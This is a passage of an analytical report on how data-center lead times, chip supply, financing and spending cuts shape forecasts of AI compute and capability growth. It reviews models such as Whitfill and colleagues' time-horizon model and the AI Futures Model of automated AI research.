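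A lease without an exit clause obliges the tenant to pay for the building, but not to fill it with chips. Lee and Greenbaum's cost assumptions imply that chips and servers make up more than half the cost of new capacity. Buyers can usually order them later than the building, so a company could keep its leases and still cut its compute by ordering fewer chips. Such a cut would take closer to the half year needed to buy GPUs than the two or three years needed for a large site. A company therefore needs longer to increase its compute than to cut it.

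Debt makes a commitment stronger. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that finances capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for five years. A company that exists only for this deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and repays its lenders from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with support from Google. The first lease at one of these sites runs for ten years.

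If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. At one of the sites, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the building. Someone else would probably keep using the chips, so a lab's bankruptcy would affect who owns the compute much more than the total amount.

Spending under these contracts could still stop partway, because the lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. Growth beyond the signed deals depends increasingly on new deals with lenders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at the five large builders was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

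### Forecasts of compute to 2031

Epoch AI finds that the compute capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Most forecasts expect growth to slow further, mainly because of limits on chip production.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 project, predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027. Better chips would multiply compute by about 1.35 a year, and making more of them would multiply it by 1.65. The near-term limits were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

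Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work but forecasts slower growth. It measures compute by the power data centers draw and projects a rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Yearly growth falls from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold at the end. The main limit is the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips. About 700 of them should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, the machines could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, which leaves little room for growth beyond the forecast unless AI takes a larger share.

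Other forecasts are much lower. The energy-data company Enverus projects that AI chip production will reach 25 gigawatts by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Europe 2031 has the world adding around 70 gigawatts in 2031 alone. The two may count power differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline has AI capital spending rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. They offer it as a reference case for testing assumptions, not as a prediction.

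Forecasts of compute spread out after about 2028 even if policies stay the same. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an update from the International Energy Agency, describes a similar pattern in electricity use. Bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, while investment in removing the bottlenecks has raised the possibility of even higher demand after 2030.

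Shortages also reduce the effect of a spending cut, because other buyers are waiting for chips. Europe 2031 assumes that building more data centers in Europe would leave the world total unchanged, since chip production is already close to its maximum. Suppose buyers want 30% more chips than factories can produce. If they halve their orders, deliveries fall by 35% instead of 50%, and the stock in year 3 of the example is 22% lower instead of 32%. A cut by a single company might not reduce the total at all.

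### Ways around the lead time

The stock equation describes how much compute exists, but developers can move chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers within weeks. A developer that raises the share for training from 10% to 40% has four times as much training compute, the same gain as 21 months of growth at 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI argued in its 2025 essay that labs could keep expanding training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Chips used for training earn no revenue, and the share can't rise above 100%. Still, two scenarios could diverge within months if a law or a race between companies changed how developers use their chips. Of the ways companies can get around the lead time, this one probably shortens the period of agreement most.

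A lab can also get compute that others already have. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large data center, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI's lead-time table lists renting as a quick option only below $30 million, but a lab with enough money can evidently avoid the wait on much larger deals when someone else has already built the capacity. Forecasts of the best AI systems depend on the leading labs' compute, so they could diverge sooner than forecasts of the world's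 total compute.

Fast construction shortens the period in which forecasts agree only for scenarios with higher investment, and mostly for the company that builds. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. At that speed, a sudden increase in investment could add capacity within months. But the builder still needs chips, and when chip factories are at their limit, sending chips to a new site leaves fewer for other sites.

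Companies also drop projects. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI notes that plans can change even after construction begins. OpenAI's withdrawal made little difference to total capacity because Microsoft took over the expansion. Epoch AI's site data show the expansion reaching the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2027.

In a general downturn, there might be no other buyers for canceled orders. Data center companies have indicated that they may slow spending if they need to, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. If buyers in the example also canceled a quarter of the deliveries due in year 2, the stock of compute would already be 16% lower that year. Unlike cancellations during a boom, widespread cancellation would therefore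 shorten the period in which the forecasts agree by a year or more.

Governments can bypass the lead time by ordering operators to switch machines off, even when customers have signed contracts to pay for the compute. Idling a third of the world's AI chips would immediately reduce the compute in use by as much as halving all new orders would in year 3 of the example. But operators could turn the chips back on as soon as the order ended.

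## How slower compute growth becomes slower capability growth

Lead times determine when two scenarios begin to differ in compute. How soon they differ in capability also depends on how much extra compute improves AI systems and how quickly those systems respond to changes in compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons.

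### The model

The first of the model's two equations makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better methods. F can be any smooth function.

The rest of the derivation uses continuous growth rates, in which compute that grows fourfold a year has a growth rate of ln 4, or 1.39. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

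growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation describes research. It comes from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate, with E, the compute used for experiments, as the only input:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

A larger λ (lambda) means that extra experiments bring more progress. A larger β (beta) means that new improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and k is a constant. If experimental compute grows steadily, the numerator and denominator end up growing at the same rate, which gives

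growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but the percentage gain would shrink each year.

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, so C and E both grow at some rate g. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant over that period, which makes F a power law, and they assume that γ will stay constant.

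They estimate γ at about 0.45, so with fixed algorithms, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. For λ/β, they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grow about threefold a year. With these values, the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to the historical seven months.

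This match does not show that slower compute growth would slow capabilities. Compute growth never slowed much between 2019 and 2025, so the data contain no example of a slowdown's effects. Two quantities that both grow exponentially for six years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. The causal claim comes from the second equation, which leaves out both human researchers and AI systems that do AI research.

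### How fast capabilities respond

Whitfill and colleagues assume that capability growth responds immediately to a change in compute growth. They justify this with their estimate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life of months, although they note that training and releasing a model also take time.

We can work out the adjustment from their equations. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves the continuous growth rate, and that λ is 1, so doubling the number of experiments doubles progress.

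| Time since compute growth halved | Doubling time of the time horizon | Fall in its growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 6.8 months | none |
| Just after | 9.1 months | 26% |
| 1 year | 11.7 months | 42% |
| 2 years | 12.7 months | 47% |
| Long run | 13.6 months | 50% |

About half of the slowdown comes immediately, from slower growth in training compute. The rest follows as algorithmic progress slows. This scenario falls behind one without a slowdown by a factor of two after about 18 months, compared with 14 months if algorithmic progress responded immediately. With λ at one half and λ/β unchanged, it takes about 20 months. In this model, the lag in algorithmic progress therefore adds only four to six months to any delay from building data centers.

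The model also gives a rough estimate of how the two spending cuts in the stock equation would affect capabilities, if we assume that a developer's research compute falls by the same percentage as the world's stock.

| Year | Time horizon if orders are halved | Time horizon if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no change | no change |
| 3 | 29% shorter | 23% shorter |
| 4 | 39% shorter | 47% shorter |
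| 5 | 44% shorter | 65% shorter |

These are upper estimates because they assume that algorithms have already fully adjusted. Halving orders once can never cut the time horizon by more than about 46%, a factor of 1.85, which is within the usual error of a single METR measurement. Flat spending produces a clearly measurable gap by year 5, when the time horizon without the cut is 2.8 times as long.

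A developer can also change how it divides its compute between training and experiments, which the constant-shares assumption rules out. Raising the training share from 10% to 40% would quickly multiply the time horizon by about 1.9. The gain would later shrink to about 1.6, because experiments would have a third less compute and algorithms would improve more slowly. Two scenarios with the same total compute could therefore have time horizons that differ by a factor of almost two within the time it takes to train a model.

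### The test on two model families

If the time horizon is a power law in effective compute, then plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Models built with different algorithms should fall on parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

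They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted lines with the same slope but a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (a partial R-squared of 0.906).

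The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text relative to their size. The ratio of text to model size has probably stayed closer to constant among the models that METR measures. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

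The straight line is reasonable evidence that, with fixed algorithms, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by a similar amount. But the test covers only two families, and some flattening remains at the top after the adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive, and they acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would also pass it. The second equation accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown, and the test can't check it, because comparing AI models with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute produces better algorithms.

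### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plan

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI data. For later years they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029–2030. OpenAI's projected compute follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

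If the historical trend continued, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's plan, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the plan would delay this milestone by seven years relative to the trend. The 50% dates imply that after the slowdown begins, time horizons grow on average at less than half their previous rate.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 21 months in 2028. A milestone that AI reaches before 2028 is not delayed, and each doubling still needed after that adds 14 months to the delay. An AI's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month. If it were a quarter as long, it would need two more doublings, and the delay would be 28 months longer.

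The two forecasts agree until about 2028 only because they assume the same spending until then. If OpenAI had planned to slow down in 2026, the same equations would have made the forecasts diverge in 2026. The early agreement therefore follows from an assumption about spending, and the model provides no evidence that capabilities take years to respond to a change in compute. If forecasts under different budgets do agree for several years, lead times and existing commitments are a much better explanation than such a delay.

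Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. Whitfill and colleagues tried a curve in which γ falls as compute rises, and it fitted the two model families slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years, rather than the two in the main version. Each further doubling needs more compute than the one before, so more of the doublings fall in the period of slow growth. Increasing returns would shorten the delays.

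Adding human researchers makes the slowdown smaller. If researchers account for about two thirds of research input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year. If that continued, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, the reduction would be 36–40%.

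The effect of labor depends on the type of scenario. Investors who lose confidence in AI will probably fund fewer researchers as well as fewer chips, and if both slow equally, the full 50% reduction applies. A government that restricts only chips does not reduce hiring budgets and may increase them, because companies have money left over. An investment scenario and a governance scenario with the same compute could therefore lead to different capabilities.

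Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the compute target it gives investors by 43% between February and July 2026. If the increase raised each year's planned spending by the same percentage, growth rates would not change and the slowdown would still happen. According to the model, time horizons would be about 1.4 times as long as under the February target, a gain that would have taken about three months at the old rate of progress. To prevent the slowdown, OpenAI would have to put much more of the increase into the later years.

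Only part of this money pays for research. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes an early 2026 projection that training and running models will cost $665 billion through 2030, with training making up nearly $440 billion. Only spending on training and experiments enters the forecasting model, so a larger total that goes mostly to serving customers would have little effect on the forecast, except through the revenue it brings in.

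OpenAI's projections have been unreliable even a year ahead. Its forecast for its 2026 cash burn rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) now puts the figure at $45 billion. Cash burn also depends on revenue, so it is only a rough guide to compute, but errors this large make the timing of the 2028 slowdown very uncertain. The slowdown also may not apply to the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

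### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The size of the slowdown depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. If researchers could keep improving algorithms at the old rate without extra compute, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter, which is the immediate effect shown in the first table.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. Limiting researchers to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation, although some of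 these needed many chips for a short time. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, for innovations that needed significant computation, the total required has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have had little effect on past research could therefore seriously hinder research by then.

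Barnett's figures probably understate the compute that research uses. They leave out failed experiments, most of the later work that confirms an idea at larger scale, and unpublished innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so some innovations that used more compute than a cap would allow might still have been possible under it.

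Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that they are very unequal. The researchers trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer's advantage increased with scale, from needing 7.9 times less compute at an easy target to 29 times less at a harder one.

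Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute used in 2023 and estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3,360. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested each saved less than a factor of two, and the combined savings were smaller than the separate savings would imply. For small models trained with about 10^16 operations, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20-fold.

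Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are compatible, because a discovery that takes little compute to make can still need a lot of compute to be useful. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Transformer used only about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A strict compute cap in 2017 would probably not have prevented the Transformer's invention, but it would have kept models too small for developers to get most of the benefit.

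This dependence also takes effect sooner than the one in Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which slower growth in experimental compute reduces the flow of new ideas over months. If the benefit of existing ideas depends on training compute, that part of algorithmic progress slows as soon as growth in training compute does. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers trained with ever more compute would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, even if nobody invented anything new. This apparent gain would immediately fall to about 28% a year if compute growth halved, and to zero if compute stopped growing. They warn that energy shortages, limited chip supply or regulation could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

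Gundlach and colleagues' evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating from such experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also covers no innovations after 2023 and includes no experiments on training data or on the later stages of training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Its result is a good reason to expect some dependence on scale, but it does not show how strong that dependence is for current models.

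It is also unclear whether researchers can replace experimental compute with more labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024, and their answer depends on how an experiment is defined. In their basic analysis, compute and labor are substitutes, so a lab short of chips could compensate by adding researchers. When they accounted for useful experiments having to grow with the largest models, compute and labor became complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute.

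Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies settle the question by randomly giving research teams different amounts of compute and labor. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. No company has published such results, which would improve forecasts of a slowdown more than another estimate based on past trends would.

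### Recent gains that outran compute

The best evidence against strict proportionality is that time horizons have recently grown much faster than compute. In the model, time horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year when compute grows fourfold, but they are now growing about tenfold a year. AI models reached tasks of about a work week in 2026, while the historical trend, even without a slowdown, would have put this around 2028. The version with diminishing returns delayed one-week tasks by a further seven years, which was far too pessimistic.

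Compute spending did not accelerate nearly enough to explain this. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it considers better data the most likely explanation. Developers now filter their training text more carefully, generate synthetic text for the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for AI agents.

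Faster progress in software could account for the gains, but if compute grows fourfold a year and γ is 0.45, software efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year to lengthen time horizons tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that it improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A tenfold improvement would lengthen time horizons only about fivefold a year.

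MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives higher estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year depending on the averaging method. But it measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. They can do that partly by training a small model on the output of a larger one, which doesn't help anyone build the first model with a new capability, so these estimates probably overstate progress at the frontier. γ may also be higher for current models than it was for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

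Defenders of the model can reply that total research compute kept growing even when the compute for the largest training runs did not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. Better data may also depend on compute, since developers use AI models to generate and filter it. Nobody has observed such rapid progress while a leading lab's total compute was growing slowly.

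Another possible reply is that part of the acceleration is temporary. Developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its compute can grow no faster than the total does. This argument is sound, but it implies that progress will slow again, and the growth in time horizons has not yet slowed.

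On these replies, compute still matters, but the ratio between its growth and that of time horizons is not constant. The effect of a future slowdown depends on whether the progress beyond the historical trend needs growing compute. If it does, halving compute growth would eventually lengthen the current doubling time of time horizons from 3.6 to 7.2 months. If all of that progress would continue regardless, the doubling time would rise only to about 4.9 months. Ignoring the adjustment period, time horizons with and without the slowdown would differ by a factor of two after about 7 months in the first case and 14 months in the second. The slowdown's effect would become visible fairly soon either way, but the eventual gap would be much smaller in the second case.

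Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. At the current rate, AI systems will have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month by about the middle of 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues forecast for this milestone would disappear. AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person a year around the second half of 2028, so a slowdown that began then would mainly delay systems capable of longer tasks.

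## Feedback from AI research and from AI revenue

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends only on compute. The model leaves out the two feedback loops, through AI research and AI revenue, that could turn a small early difference between scenarios into a large later one. The AI Futures Project models the research loop inside a leading AI company, while Epoch AI's GATE model covers the whole economy, including investment.

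### The research loop in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version of the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are the company's compute and human workforce over time. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The simulation then repeats five steps:

1. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over more coding tasks, which adds to the work of the human engineers.
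2. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many useful experiments the company can run. A shortage of either makes the other less useful.
3. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. Research effort improves software efficiency.
5. Better software makes training compute go further, which produces more capable AI for step 1.

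The equation for step 4 is

growth of S = R / S^b

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues use nearly the same equation, but their research effort depends only on experiment compute. Here it also rises as AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments.

The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers instead. After that, further gains in coding matter less and less because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Progress then depends mostly on research taste, until AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research by itself.

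Policy and investment affect the forecast through the model's inputs. A spending cut slows the growth of compute, and a legal cap can reduce the amount immediately. One pair of simulations used parameters from Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model, which at the time gave a date of 2030 for the Automated Coder. When training and experiment compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the milestone moved to 2039, but when growth stopped at the start of 2029, it moved only to March 2031, a delay of about a year.

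The effect is small at first because a freeze leaves the company with all the compute it already has. By a rough estimate from the same exercise, growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growth in the human workforce accounts for the rest. When compute stops growing, software progress slows only as the experiments the company couldn't run add up. The simulations therefore agree at first and diverge later, even without a lead time for data centers.

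In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported moving his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of rapid progress in coding agents. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a later update, the AI Futures Project said its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. A third forecaster ran the model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, then lowered it to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out.

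The April forecasts relied on time horizons. The later update also uses company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today and 20 for the Automated Coder, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

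Measurements of current uplift differ widely, though. The lowest estimate the AI Futures Project considers is 1.04, from a METR study, although METR thought this figure was too low. A survey of Anthropic staff gave 4. With the same doubling time, the Automated Coder would be about 44 months away if uplift is 1.04 and about 13 months away if it is 4.

The project also now states that all its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Previously, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for such a slowdown. Their dates are now conditional on a single governance scenario.

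### When an early difference grows

Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. Better software then means more or better AI researchers, so research effort rises with software efficiency. But ideas also get harder to find, so whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort is 1% higher throughout. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build their model around the same quantity.

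If r is above 1, each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows.

The same condition determines what happens to a head start. Suppose two projects follow the same equation, one has twice the software efficiency of the other, and the trailing project is currently improving tenfold a year. If research effort is proportional to software efficiency, the leader's advantage changes as follows.

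| Returns to research | Ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In all three cases, the project that is behind follows the leader's path about 3.6 months later, whether the level gap grows, persists or shrinks. A brief disruption that delays a project by a few months could therefore lead to a very large level gap, even if the delay never grows. The delay grows only if the disruption permanently changes the project's inputs.

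In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding condition is that research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies research taste by more than 2^b, progress can accelerate without extra compute or further gains in coding. Under the parameters that Lifland, who helped build the model, chose at the end of 2025, the chance of this was 38%.

### What a tenfold cut in research compute does

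In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run of a company's best AI model explicitly, because a software improvement helps only once a developer has trained a model with it. In this version of the simulation, cutting the company's research compute tenfold made progress about 6 times slower at the median, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applied equally to experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models.

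The sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute and human workforce stayed at their level just before the cut. A company whose compute kept growing would progress faster, so the slowdown relative to an unrestricted scenario would be more than sixfold.

Progress slows immediately, but capability does not fall. Let M be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model so far, and let T be the training compute it uses per year. Then

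yearly increase in M = T × S

M is a stock and T is a flow. Cutting T to a tenth does not reduce M, because the company keeps its trained model and can go on improving it, but M then grows at a tenth of its previous rate.

A simpler model, which calculates effective compute by multiplying all past training compute by current software efficiency, can't represent the cut properly. If the cut reduces past training compute tenfold, capability drops at once, as if the company had lost its best AI model. If past training compute is left unchanged, the model applies the gains from each new algorithm to every past training run and so understates the cut's effect.

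After the initial drop, progress partly recovers. To illustrate, suppose research effort rises by a% when compute rises by 1%, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Immediately after the cut, research effort is lower by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, so software improves about 4 times more slowly, while capability grows 10 times more slowly. Because software is now improving faster than capability, each unit of training compute adds proportionally more to M than it did just after the cut, and capability growth picks up. Software also gets harder to improve as it improves relative to capability, so its growth slows. The two growth rates meet at about a sixth of the original pace.

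This gives a formula for the long-run slowdown, N. Compare the two companies when they reach the same capability. The one with less compute needs better software to get there, by a factor of 10/N, because it has a tenth of the training compute but also grows N times more slowly. Its software progress is slower by 10^a because of lower research effort, and by a further (10/N)^b because its remaining ideas are harder to find. Therefore

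N = 10^a × (10/N)^b

and solving for N gives

N = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4/1.8 = 0.78 and N is 6.0. If ideas never got harder to find, b would be 0 and N would be 10^a, the factor by which research effort alone falls. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, software would hardly improve and N would approach 10. Other cuts can be calculated by replacing 10 with another number. For example, using 2 shows that halving research compute slows progress by a factor of 1.7.

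The next table applies these values to a frozen company whose effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, roughly the current pace of software progress. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that time horizons rise 0.45% for each 1% increase in effective compute.

| Time since the cut | Slowdown in progress | Gap in effective compute | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 10 times | none | none |
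| 6 months | 8.6 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 7.8 times | 7.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 6.8 times | 56 times | 6.1 times |
| Long run | 6 times | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The gap in time horizon reaches a factor of two, the usual measurement error, after about nine months. If a government suddenly imposed such a cut on all leading companies, forecasts with and without the cut would agree for less than a year. They would agree for longer only if the cut were much smaller or took time to reach the companies' computers.

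The gap keeps growing in this example because AI does more of the research as it improves, and the company with less compute has worse AI researchers because it is behind. In the compute-only model, by contrast, halving chip orders once could never shorten time horizons by more than about 46%. But the gap only keeps growing if feedback is strong enough to keep the frozen company's growth from slowing. If feedback is weaker, the ratio between the two companies eventually levels off, even though the company with less compute still takes 6 times as long to get from one milestone to the next.

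The 3.5–8 interval is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The other important parameter is how much experiment compute affects research effort, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. The capability level at which the cut happens matters less. With median parameters, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6 depending on that level, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder.

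The calculation also treats training as one continuous run that never restarts. A cut would slow a company more if it had to train a new model from scratch, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger. But the calculation cuts all three uses of compute equally, and a company might reduce the slowdown by protecting the most valuable one.

### Bottlenecks in the research loop

The main argument against strong feedback is that AI researchers still need compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a standard economic formula that combines compute and research labor. A parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other, and when it is negative, a shortage of one limits how much the other can help. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress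 only about 30-fold without more compute.

A 30-fold speed-up would still be very large, but the limit depends heavily on ρ. If compute and labor have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), or 32 for ρ = −0.2, 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 2 for ρ = −1. The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of about −0.16, but it also assumes diminishing returns to labor, and in that model extra coding labor alone can raise research effort by at most about 15-fold.

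A compute bottleneck weakens the research loop but makes restrictions on compute more effective. When AI labor is plentiful and compute is scarce, research effort depends almost entirely on compute. In the AI Futures Model, ten times as much experiment compute currently gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, so a is about 0.4. As AI labor becomes abundant, a rises toward a ceiling of about 0.65. With b at 0.8, the slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute then rises from a factor of 4.6 to 6.4. Someone who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself, on the grounds that compute will run out, should therefore expect a large gap between scenarios with different amounts of compute.

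Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery are hardly better than one. Most models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, with diminishing returns but no maximum speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes today, because some improvements have to be built and tested before anyone can design the next ones.

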